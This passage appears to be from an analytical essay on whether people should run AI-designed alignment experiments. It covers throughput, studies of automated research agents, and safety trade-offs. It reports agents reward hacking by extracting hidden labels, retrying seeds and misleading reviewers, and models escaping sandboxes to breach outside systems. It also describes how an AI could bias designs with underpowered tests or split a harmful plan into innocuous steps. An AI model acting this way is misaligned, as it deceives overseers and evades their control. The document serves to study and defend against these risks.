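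Laboratory researchers are also developing systems that watch the executor at work. Hong and colleagues mention augmented reality as a possible way to convey practical skills. They cite LabOS (Cong and colleagues, 2025), whose title describes an AI co-scientist "that sees and works with humans" through extended reality, which uses headsets and glasses to mix digital images with the wearer's surroundings. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes APEX, a similar system that uses mixed-reality goggles. A scientist quoted in *Beyond the Desk* (2026) imagined a camera-based assistant that would keep track of things she was too busy to look at.

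A camera could show an AI that a capacitor was on the bench instead of in a frame. It would add much less in machine-learning research, where the executor does nearly everything on a computer. Recording her commands and their output is simpler than filming her and gives the AI text it can search. Watching is also not always enough, since some of the laser builders failed even after visiting a laboratory with a working laser.

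### What the researcher learns by debugging

Knowledge that doesn't reach the AI can still be useful to the person who ran the experiment. A researcher who traces the failed run to the length limit learns how the training data are structured and what a suspicious loss curve looks like. She will probably find the next such bug sooner, and she can explain to colleagues why they should not trust the result.

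The person would learn less if an AI did this work for her. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared an assistant that edits a person's code directly with one that only offers help in a chat, and later asked participants to extend the program they had made. According to its title, "Coding Agents Improve Productivity but Harm Understanding". This matters especially to alignment teams, because they may have to judge whether an AI's research is sound.

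The remedies may reduce this benefit. If the AI receives every log, it may find the bug before the researcher looks for it, and she may simply apply the fix. A team could ask her to write down her own explanation before she reads the AI's. That would take more of her time, but it would also give the AI her hunches, which the logs don't contain.

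## Throughput compared with agents that run their own code

Writing down her own explanation of every failed run takes some of a researcher's time. Whether a team can spare that time depends on whether it runs out of people or computing power first. Its compute capacity is the number of experiments its processors can run in a week:

compute capacity = available GPU-hours / GPU-hours per experiment

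A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. When people run the experiments, the number completed is the smaller of the two capacities:

experiments per week = min(labour capacity, compute capacity)

Ten people can handle 200 experiments a week if each one takes one person two hours. Suppose they also have 10,000 GPU-hours a week, the output of about 60 GPUs running continuously. If each experiment takes 1 GPU-hour, the team completes a fiftieth of the 10,000 experiments that agents could complete by keeping every GPU busy. If each experiment takes 100 GPU-hours, the GPUs can run only 100 a week. The people can handle that many with time to spare, so the team completes as many experiments as agents could.

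The break-even point is the size of experiment at which the two capacities are equal:

GPU-hours per experiment = available GPU-hours × handling time / human hours = 10,000 × 2 / 400 = 50

Doubling the number of processors raises this to 100 GPU-hours, and halving the handling time lowers it to 25. A team that buys processors faster than it hires people will therefore lose more and more throughput to human execution, unless its experiments grow at the same rate.

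The formula leaves out the nights and weekends when proposals wait for a person, which slow the work even when labour is not the limit. It also assumes that agents can produce experiments as fast as the processors can run them.

### A search with no people in it

The automatic executor that Si and colleagues built has three parts. The implementer gives a language model the idea and an existing training program, and prompts it for ten versions of the necessary code change. If a version doesn't fit into the program, the model uses the error message to revise it, up to twice. The implementer then passes on the first version that fits, which may not do what the idea describes. The scheduler regularly checks for new programs, works out what hardware each one needs and prepares the job. The worker, a cluster of graphics processors, runs the experiment and uploads the score, the log and the code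 changes. If the program crashes, the idea gets no valid result.

Si and colleagues used this executor to search for ways to improve the fine-tuning of a small model on mathematics problems, with 50 ideas in each batch, and ways to train a small language model from scratch more quickly, with 80 in each batch. Each search lasted ten rounds, so it tested 500 ideas for the first task and 800 for the second.

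| Task | Baseline | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems (higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time to reach a set error (lower is better) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results come from very different competitors. The 68.8% score was the best by a student in a Stanford graduate course that assigned the same task. The 2.1-minute time was the record on a public leaderboard for fast training, and the AI's best program took about nine times as long.

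The results of earlier rounds helped the search. With GPT-5 proposing ideas, Si and colleagues compared the search with sampling the same number of ideas without feedback. The two performed about equally after 80 ideas, but the search did much better after 160 and 240. A human-executed loop could keep this advantage if the people running the experiments report their results properly.

Not every search needed so many experiments, since running more of them helps much less once the model proposing them has run out of good ideas. Claude-4.5-Sonnet found the 69.4% method in the third batch, after about 150 ideas, mostly by adjusting training settings. Both Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5 tended to stop improving early. Only Claude-4.5-Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on, and its best method for faster training came in the last of the ten batches.

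Most of the completed runs also failed as research. Ideas that changed the algorithm, and not just the settings, did worse than the baseline on average, for all three models and on both tasks.

Training the proposer on the results did not help much either. On the mathematics task, the average score rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 updates, with failed ideas counting as zero, but the best score did not clearly improve. The model had learned to propose safe ideas. On the other task, versions of the same two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 by the end.

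AI proposals tend to be alike even without such training. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that AI-generated ideas covered 7.5% less ground than papers by people in the same research areas. A team that has people run its experiments can't train the proposer on thousands of results, but on this evidence it doesn't yet lose much.

### The same 800 ideas by hand

The participants in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* spent an average of 93.7 hours on each AI idea. At that pace, 800 ideas would take about 75,000 hours, or three and a half years for ten people. At the study's pay of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for each finished project, the work would cost about $2 million.

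This greatly overstates the difference between people and the automatic executor. The participants built whole projects, often with several datasets and baselines, and wrote them up as papers. Si and colleagues' executor only had to change an existing program whose data, baseline and scoring were already in place. A fairer estimate uses the invented handling times from the earlier comparison of ways to run an experiment.

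| Work for each idea | Hours per idea | Total hours for 800 ideas | Weeks for ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole project and a paper | 93.7 | 74,960 | 187 |
| Writing the code by hand | 8 | 6,400 | 16 |
| Reading and launching an assistant's code | 2 | 1,600 | 4 |

Each of the 800 experiments ran for 25 minutes on eight GPUs, or 3.3 GPU-hours, so a cluster with 10,000 GPU-hours a week could finish all of them in two days. Taking four weeks instead would make the search much slower but not impossible. For the mathematics task, ten people could have reached the winning batch in less than a week.

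### Agents working on alignment problems

Anthropic's researchers have published two studies in which agents worked on alignment problems with a measurable score. The first concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker and less accurate one. People may face the same problem if they have to train systems that are more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

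performance gap recovered = (method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% when trained on correct labels, a training method that reaches 70% recovers half of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) set nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on this problem. Each had its own isolated computing environment and a different, loosely described research direction. The agents shared their findings and code, and sent their predictions to a separate program for scoring. After five days and a total of 800 agent-hours, their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the researchers had spent seven days on the same problem and recovered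 0.23.

That comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers tuned four published methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were in effect using the test data to choose their methods. The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 is too wide to dismiss, but it doesn't measure how much better agents are at running experiments.

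Wen and colleagues' observations from developing the system are more useful for judging human execution. Progress was much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance than when agents developed their ideas as they worked. Many of the ideas written in advance sounded good but failed, and agents free to change course would have dropped them at the first bad sign. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also did worse than prescribing none, because agents without one ran quick tests that used little compute before committing to full training. Wen and colleagues did not check these observations at full scale. If they hold, a count of experiments understates how much relying on people hinders the search, since an AI that waits for a person's report can't stop a bad run after ten minutes and try something else.

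The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. In the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right. In the coding data, they grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often correct. They also ran the solutions to see whether they worked. They could extract hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start a training run, and used the model that scored best by chance to train the next one.

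None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the system. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours of work. A researcher who returned two scores a week would keep an AI close to that limit, but would also slow its legitimate progress.

The best method also worked on the mathematics and coding data, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's own judgements well enough, so the method may still have promise. However, there is not yet a confirmed gain at that scale from the 800 hours of work.

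In the second study, from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. On some failures the best human idea was easy to beat, because every human idea scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities. For the four failures where at least one human idea succeeded, the average was 8.6 hours. Each human idea had only one attempt, so the figures are better evidence of the value of repeated attempts than of who has better ideas.

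In the study, five agents tried about 150 methods for each failure in at most 48 hours. That is at most 240 hours of agent time, or about 1.6 hours per method, half an hour of which was training. The agents spent much of the rest reading earlier results, writing the mini-paper and waiting for approval and scoring.

| | Agent | Person at two hours per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Methods per week | 105 | 20 |
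| Cost per method, without computing power | about $6 | $300 |

The costs use the study's rates of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for a researcher. An agent's 105 methods a week is well below the 280 in the earlier illustration of 30-minute runs, which allowed only six minutes for an agent to handle each run. An agent is about five times as productive as a person on this kind of task, but the larger advantage is that a team can run dozens of agents at once.

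Cheating was less of a problem than in the weak-to-strong study. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent had trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents copied the format of the tests into their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a best method. Cheating was probably less of a problem partly because the agents handed over a trained model and never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

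The best methods generally worked outside the tests used to find them. On all ten failures, the top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This depended on careful measurement. When a team of agents had only one prompt-injection test to improve, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On two other tests of the same weakness, it closed 2.0% of the gap in one case and made the model worse by 11.9% in the other. More experiments would not have fixed this, because each would have used the same misleading score.

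### Completed experiments and rejected papers

Many research questions have no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two such questions, taken from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for graphics processors. People who had written the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

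The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had nevertheless done all the engineering, repairing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agent, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but they did not help get the experiments to work.

The agents showed poor judgement about which experiments to run and what the results meant. Both began with sensible hypotheses, then rejected them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside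 the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

More throughput would not have saved these projects, because the agents had time and money left but no useful plan for spending them. Automatic reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later criticised, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the research.

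This result is also awkward for human-executed loops, because people take over running the experiments, which the agents already did well, and the AI is still left with the design work that the agents did badly. Having people run the experiments would help only if they also told the AI that its dataset was too small or that it had given up too early, and then they would be sharing the design work.

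The study covered only two questions, so it can't show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach after spending months on it. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software ran into nearly all the same problems. Both reviewers praised the agents' literature reviews and found some minor results interesting. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. If anything, the agents were too willing to abandon an attractive claim for a negative result.

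Agents also take human time even when they succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. The figure does not measure how long the interventions took.

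Labour capacity therefore limits agents too, with steering time in place of handling time. If a person spent an average of 15 minutes steering each task, ten people could supervise 1,600 tasks a week, eight times the 200 experiments they could run themselves. If steering took an hour, they could supervise only 400. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had grown too, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

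### How much throughput people cost

Sizes taken from real experiments give a better idea of the lost throughput than round numbers do. The table again assumes ten people, two hours of handling per experiment and 10,000 GPU-hours a week.

| Experiment | GPU-hours | Experiments the processors could run | Experiments people could run | Factor lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model in the August study by Chen and colleagues | 0.5 | 20,000 | 200 | 100 |
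| Testing one idea for faster training (Si and colleagues) | 3.3 | 3,000 | 200 | 15 |
| Repeating a result about personas once (Kirgis and colleagues) | 7 | 1,400 | 200 | 7 |
| The last test in the personas project, nine hours on three processors | 27 | 370 | 200 | 1.9 |
| An invented large run | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The largest factors are upper limits, because a team would need many agents to reach them. At 1.6 hours per method, completing 20,000 methods a week would take 190 agents running continuously and cost about $128,000 in model fees. Ten agents would complete about 1,050, roughly five times as many as ten people. For short experiments, human execution reduces the number completed by a factor of 5 to 100, depending mainly on how many agents the team would otherwise use. For experiments above 50 GPU-hours, labour is no longer the limit, though people's working hours still add delay.

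Alignment research may move towards the lower rows of the table. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days, which would make each test much longer. They have also tried a larger target by using Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the agent tested just over 50 solutions and reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the released model. Ten people could handle 50 experiments in a quarter of a week if all the proposals arrived together. If one proposal arrived each working day, waiting for them would stretch the same work to an impractical ten weeks.

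The loss in reliable findings is probably smaller than the loss in completed runs, because each extra attempt tends to add less than the one before. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and each experiment tests a new, unrelated idea, the best of 200 ideas would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Fifty times as many experiments would therefore increase the best idea's lead over the average by less than half. If half of the variation in scores is noise, about half of the winner's apparent lead is luck, and a team that trusts the highest score will probably get a lower one when it repeats the run.

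Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they had another AI question the trained models in open-ended conversations, a test whose scores the agents had not been trying to improve.

| Failure (lower scores are safer) | Untrained model | Method near the middle of the ranking | Top method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Most of the work of moving from the middle of the ranking to the top seems to have gone into improving the agents' own scores. Chen and colleagues examined only four methods for each of two failures, and they treat the pattern as an open question. The mid-ranked methods also came from a long search, so a team couldn't count on finding equally good ones in its first few attempts.

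Throughput may matter more than the bell curve suggests. Research may depend on a few exceptional ideas that are more common than the curve predicts, and an AI that learns from each result does better than one drawing ideas at random, as the search by Si and colleagues showed. It is therefore uncertain how many findings are lost when throughput is lower. The loss is likely to be largest for problems with cheap runs and a trustworthy score, and smallest for questions like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where the agents ran hundreds of experiments without reaching an answer.

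Processors that people can't keep busy may be put to other uses. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for safety reasons. In the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, but growth in similar work on other models offset about 85% of the fall. An alignment team that slows down inside a large company may likewise lose its computing power to other teams, perhaps ones making models more capable.

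### The same proposals with a different executor

All these estimates rely on a calculation, because the published comparisons mostly change the proposer and the executor together, or change only the proposer.

| Comparison | Who proposed | Who executed |
|---|---|---|
| *The Ideation-Execution Gap* | AI or people | People |
| Wen and colleagues | Agents or two researchers | The same agents or researchers |
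| Chen and colleagues | Agents or 28 researchers | The agents, or the study's team for the human ideas |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Agents or the original researchers | The same agents or researchers |
| Si and colleagues, in a side experiment | Claude-4.5-Sonnet | Claude-4.5-Sonnet or GPT-5 |

When the agents in the weak-to-strong study beat two researchers, for example, they had different ideas, ran more experiments and saw every log. The result doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

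The side experiment by Si and colleagues comes closest to isolating the executor's effect. They had either Claude-4.5-Sonnet or GPT-5 turn Claude-4.5-Sonnet's ideas into code. On the mathematics task, 84% of ideas produced a valid result with Claude as the executor and 42% with GPT-5. On the task of training a model faster, the shares were 90% and 78%. With 50 ideas in each group, the first difference is almost five times its standard error and can't plausibly be chance. The second is only 1.7 times its standard error, so it might be chance.

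Changing the executor can therefore halve the number of usable results even when the ideas stay the same. Claude may have understood its own brief descriptions better than another model could, or GPT-5 may have been worse at this kind of programming, since it also completed fewer of its own ideas. A person would also have to interpret the brief descriptions, but could ask the AI what it meant. Both executors were AI models, and a valid result only means that the program ran and returned a score.

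Comparing the two biology projects that used GPT-5 doesn't isolate the effect of the executor either, because their tasks were different. Red Queen Bio compared people with a robot, but only on a single reaction, not over a series of rounds. The project at Ginkgo's automated laboratory does suggest that a machine can carry out designs without many gross errors slipping through. According to R&D World, only two of its 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one of them, a conversion error left the mixtures containing only two sugars. Smith and colleagues report that software had already checked that the robots could carry out the designs. A technician might have noticed the sugar error, but would have had to inspect hundreds of plates to catch both mistakes.

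No known trial in machine-learning research gives the same AI's proposals to both people and agents, though one may exist. It would not be hard to have one AI write 100 complete proposals, then have people and an agent each carry out all of them. Reviewers who didn't know whether a person or the agent had done each run would then check how many runs finished, how many followed the proposal and how many supported their reported conclusions.

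At two hours per experiment, the human share of the first stage would take ten people half a week. A second stage could test the loop itself by giving two copies of the AI the same starting results and having each design several further rounds, with people running one copy's experiments and an agent running the other's. If both copies were allowed the same number of experiments, any difference would come from the quality of the execution and the reports, whereas giving them the same number of weeks would also include the effect of people's lower throughput.

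## What human execution makes safer and what it leaves open

Having people run an AI's experiments is slower than letting an agent run them, so it is worth doing only if it prevents harm that a supervised agent could cause. The AI has no live connection to machines or networks. Its proposals take effect only as fast as people carry them out, and those people can refuse to run any experiment.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why these limits matter. Models in a test environment meant to be isolated reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly and reviewed the remaining work case by case.

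On September 20, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Work resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the live internet and practising on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Business Standard reports that OpenAI will keep the block until it has adequate safeguards. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

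An AI that can only hand a proposal to a person could not have done any of this directly. But human execution would not necessarily have prevented these incidents, which happened while OpenAI was training and testing agents. Agents have to act to be trained and tested, so even if a person had launched every run by hand, the agent inside could still have escaped. Human execution limits the AI that designs an experiment, but if the experiment studies another agent, that agent needs its own containment.

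Slowness also gives people time to notice a problem. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the document, OpenAI can now stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But a person or monitor first has to notice that something is wrong. When people run the experiments, the work stops by default because no new experiment starts until a person acts.

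The power to refuse helps only if the researcher can recognise a bad proposal. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten experiments and she has a 20% chance of spotting the problem in each. If those chances are independent, the probability that she misses it in all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If every experiment looks harmless on its own, she may well approve them all.

### How a proposal can do harm

An oracle's answers affect the world because people act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke pessimistically assume that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that the oracle would give that answer if it could. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" can only pick from a list of answers that people believe to be safe, which in the extreme case contains only "yes" and "no".

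A team could apply this to research by having the AI choose from a menu of 32 experiments, so that each choice conveys five bits (2⁵ = 32). At a common estimate of about one bit per letter of English, a free-form proposal of 500 words conveys roughly 2,500 bits, and any code adds more. Letting the AI design its own experiments therefore gives up most of the protection that a short list provides.

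Even short answers can be dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs ten bits, when people are confident only that messages of up to five bits are safe. Two oracles could supply five bits each, but the combined message may still be dangerous. The scheme is safe only if people can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. When people run an AI's experiments, they do get a result before the next round, but it doesn't reveal why the AI wanted the experiment.

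Suppose that over three months an AI proposes experiments on which training examples make a model hide its mistakes, which planted faults the team's monitors miss, and which habits survive further training. These are ordinary questions in alignment research, but together the answers would help someone build a model with lasting faults that the team cannot detect. A reviewer who sees one proposal at a time has little reason to refuse any of them. Another person could help by reading the whole series every few rounds and asking what else the results could be used for, although they might not think of this use.

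A proposal can also influence the result it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its predictions, but making them public changed the profits. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. Similarly, a researcher who reads that a new method is very promising may spend an extra week tuning it and no time tuning the baseline.

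The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by learning only from answers that nobody reads, but this approach works poorly for designing experiments. If nobody reads a proposal, a machine would have to run the experiment without any human check.

A biased design can mislead a team without containing a false statement. Suppose that, in the invented experiment on cheating, training on cheating solutions really raises the rate of false answers by 5 percentage points. The team will believe there is an effect only if the measured gap is at least two standard errors. With 500 questions, two standard errors are 5 points, so the experiment has a 50% chance of detecting the effect. With 50 questions, two standard errors are 16 points, and the chance falls to about 8%.

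An AI that wanted the team to think such training was harmless could therefore propose 50 questions, give cost as the reason, and usually get the result it wanted. A careless AI might make the same proposal, and the team couldn't tell the two apart from one example. The team can guard against this by requiring every proposal to state its chance of detecting the effect. It is harder to write a rule against a badly chosen metric or baseline, such as the use of factual accuracy to measure stereotypes, which the executor had to replace.

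Code can do harm more directly. If the AI writes the training script and a researcher runs it without reading it, the script has the same access she does, which may include the internet and her colleagues' files. The AI has then acted on a machine, though with a delay. Since people tend to read less carefully as the amount of code grows, a team should run AI-written code in an isolated environment even when a person launches it.

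### Why the AI's training matters as well as its use

These dangers would be smaller if the AI had no goals to pursue through its proposals. Bengio and colleagues hope to train such an AI. The training objective of their Scientist AI does not depend on interaction with the real world, so training never rewards the system for making something happen.

The system's probabilities could still show people which experiment to run. A standard measure of how informative an experiment would be is expected information gain:

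information gain = H(result) − average of H(result | theory)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula measures how much less uncertain the result would be, on average, if the correct theory were known. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One gives a 90% chance that a certain kind of training lowers a model's honesty, and the other gives 10%. Testing this has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. If the theories gave 60% and 40%, the gain would be only 0.03 bits, so the experiment would be a poor use of a researcher's week.

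A simple program could do this calculation for every candidate experiment and select the best. The AI would only have to supply probabilities, which people could check against the results. This makes it harder for the AI to bias a design, because it would have to misstate its predictions repeatedly without being caught. However, a person or an AI still has to list the candidates, and the program cannot select a good experiment that is missing from the list. The system Bengio and colleagues propose is also still a research plan, and has not yet been shown to design useful experiments.

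A team that has people run AI-designed experiments today would use an ordinary language model to design them. Developers train the leading models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks such as programming. If this training gives a model aims of its own, it still has them when someone uses it only to write proposals. Human execution limits what a model can reach, but doesn't change whether its training has made it an agent. This is a serious objection to treating human execution as an easy substitute for a Scientist AI. The limits are still useful, because a model with bad aims can do less damage without a network connection.

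The loop may even encourage the behaviour that a non-agentic design is meant to avoid. To keep agency from emerging, Bengio and colleagues propose, among other measures, avoiding persistent internal or external recurrence. In a human-executed loop, the AI's proposals change what people do, and the results return to the AI for months. A team could reduce this recurrence by starting a new conversation each round and supplying only the experimental record. But the record would still contain the AI's earlier proposals, and the AI might continue them.

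A different objection is that developers won't be satisfied with building tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that systems which choose their own actions will outcompete those that only provide information. Agents are more useful commercially because they don't wait for a person to act on each answer. They can also become more intelligent because they can learn to choose well which data to collect and how to use their computing power. If Gwern is right, even someone who wants only good answers will get the best ones from an agent.

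When people run the experiments, the AI keeps part of this advantage because it still decides which data to collect, only more slowly. In the earlier search for the smallest harmful number of cheating examples, choosing each experiment based on the previous result reduced the number of experiments from 15 to four.

Gwern's argument is a prediction about what competing developers will build, and it has little bearing on whether they should. A law, an agreement or a bad enough accident could change the prediction. OpenAI's response to its own incidents gives some support to both sides. The company accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research, but it restored code execution soon after July, halted training for only 11 days in September, and chose to keep the agents and cut off internet access.

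### Rewarding results or rewarding plans

Training the AI on the results of its experiments makes the problem of aims worse. If the AI earns a reward whenever people report a high score, those people become its actuators, like the motors that turn commands into movement in a robot's arm. They act on its text, their actions produce a score, and training reinforces whatever text led to the highest scores.

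Training of this kind can give the same reward to a proposal whose method works and to one that persuaded the researcher to use an easier test, leave out a strong baseline or repeat the run until she got a lucky result. Automated researchers have found many such shortcuts on their own, and having a person run the experiments doesn't remove the incentive to look for them.

*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), offers a partial remedy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step receives credit for later rewards, so a system may learn to take an early step that looks harmless but makes it easier to cheat later. MONA removes that credit. The system learns instead from an overseer's judgement of how useful each step seems likely to be in the long run.

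For an AI that designs experiments, the two kinds of reward for round t could be written as follows, leaving out the usual discount for later rewards:

ordinary reward = sₜ + sₜ₊₁ + sₜ₊₂ + …

approval reward = aₜ

Here s is the score that people report after a round, and a is the overseer's rating of the proposal before anyone runs it. Suppose the AI proposes an easy test of honesty in round one and a method that exploits the test in round two. Under the ordinary reward, the high score in round two reinforces the choice of test. Under the approval reward it doesn't, so the AI has no incentive to propose the easy test unless the overseer rates the test highly on its own merits.

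Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar situation using a language model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded the model when the program passed the model's tests, and the model learned to write tests that were too easy. It did not learn to do this when trained with MONA. The task is much simpler than a research programme, but in both, an early choice determines how a later one will be judged.

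Rewarding approval leaves the AI with an incentive to please the overseer, so it might learn to write proposals that sound better than they are. The overseer's judgement may also be a poor guide to quality. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, reviewers' overall scores for AI ideas before and after execution had a correlation of −0.09. Training on approval alone could therefore make the proposals safer without making the research much better. Overseers can improve their judgement by studying past results. Outcomes would then influence the AI again, but only through people who had thought about why an experiment succeeded.

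Most teams that run experiments by hand will have too few results to train on, but a milder version of the problem can still arise through the prompt. An AI told every week to get the highest possible score has a reason to suggest easier tests, even if its weights never change. It would be safer to ask the AI which experiment would best distinguish between the competing explanations, and to let someone else choose the metric.

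### Comparing human execution with a sealed environment

A team worried about what an agent might do can also isolate it. The agent writes and runs its own code, but on machines with no connection to the internet or other systems.

| Threat | People run the experiments | An agent runs them in a sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | The AI has no connection, though code it wrote may have one | Depends entirely on the seal |
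| Misleading research | The AI can bias the design but can't alter the data directly | The AI can bias the design and perhaps the measurement, but leaves a full log |
| Misuse of results | More people know the method, and any of them can refuse to run it | Fewer people know the method, and fewer have to agree |
| Loss of human understanding | Smaller if people write or read the code | Larger unless people study the logs |

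The clearest advantage of human execution is in preventing escape. According to IT之家, OpenAI concluded from the July incident that isolation alone is not enough to restrain highly capable models, so it now surrounds them with several barriers and monitors what they do. Business Standard reports that OpenAI also had its own agents look for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every service that had given models limited internet access. OpenAI has fixed the problems it found, but NDTV reports that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, have found several more.

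A rule about training might also not cover a research agent. OpenAI's offline policy applies to its most capable models during training. Once a model is in internal use, employees can give it access to the internet and the company's messages and code. IT之家 says that OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system protections and live monitoring. An AI that a safety team uses for research would normally be at this later stage, so the team would have to seal the AI's environment separately.

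Running the agent on a sealed machine should be fairly easy for many alignment experiments. Training a small model on a fixed set of examples needs no internet access, and a team can copy the model, data and software onto a separate machine in advance. Keeping the machine sealed is harder when the agent needs a large shared cluster, new data or access to a model that runs elsewhere.

A sealed environment also reduces throughput much less than human execution does. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's new safeguards add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. With the same overhead, agents on the earlier team with 10,000 GPU-hours a week could run about 16,700 half-hour experiments instead of 20,000, while ten people could run 200. This comparison leaves out the engineering work, the pauses and the cost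 of accidents. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July incident alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even so, preventing escape would justify having people run thousands of small experiments only if the team thought escape was both likely and very harmful.

Human execution helps less against misleading research. When a person runs the experiment, the AI can't reach the raw data or the scoring program, so it can't tamper with them directly. But a separate scoring program that an autonomous agent can't change provides much of the same protection, and neither arrangement prevents a biased design. The agent's complete log may even make some kinds of cheating easier to detect than a person's short report would, but only if a person or a reliable monitor examines it.

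People hold the results whether humans or AI agents run the experiments, so neither arrangement does much to prevent misuse. A method for finding hidden faults in a model, for example, could help someone hide them better. Running the experiments by hand spreads this knowledge to more people, any of whom could leak it. But it also means that a research director who wanted to develop something dangerous would have to persuade several researchers to build it, and one of them might refuse or warn somebody outside. With agents, the director would need far fewer people. The need for human labour, which writers on AI control usually treat as a drawback, is therefore also a safeguard against misuse by other humans.

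How well people understand an experiment depends more on whether they write or read the code than on who runs it. Someone supervising a sealed agent can study its code and repeat its main result by hand, but is less likely to do so if the process doesn't require it.

A team can combine the two methods by having a person launch each experiment on isolated machines. The isolation protects against the dangerous case in which that person overlooks something in the code, and it takes little extra work once the environment exists. The combination still takes human time, which is the source of the most important objection to human execution.

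### If safety research has to wait for people

If safety researchers have people run their experiments and capabilities researchers do not, safety work falls behind because it depends on people, which is the situation Carlsmith warns about. The gap would keep growing, because each improvement in capability would speed up the next.

Suppose that making each new generation of models safe takes 5,000 experiments. Ten people who together run 200 a week need 25 weeks. If a new generation arrives every 40 weeks, they finish in time. If agents speed up capability research so that a new generation arrives every 20 weeks, the team falls 1,000 experiments further behind each time. It could solve this by growing to 13 people. But if the interval shrinks to five weeks, it needs 50 people, and it has to find them while the interval is shrinking. A team of agents could grow much faster than a human team,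 as long as it had the computing power.

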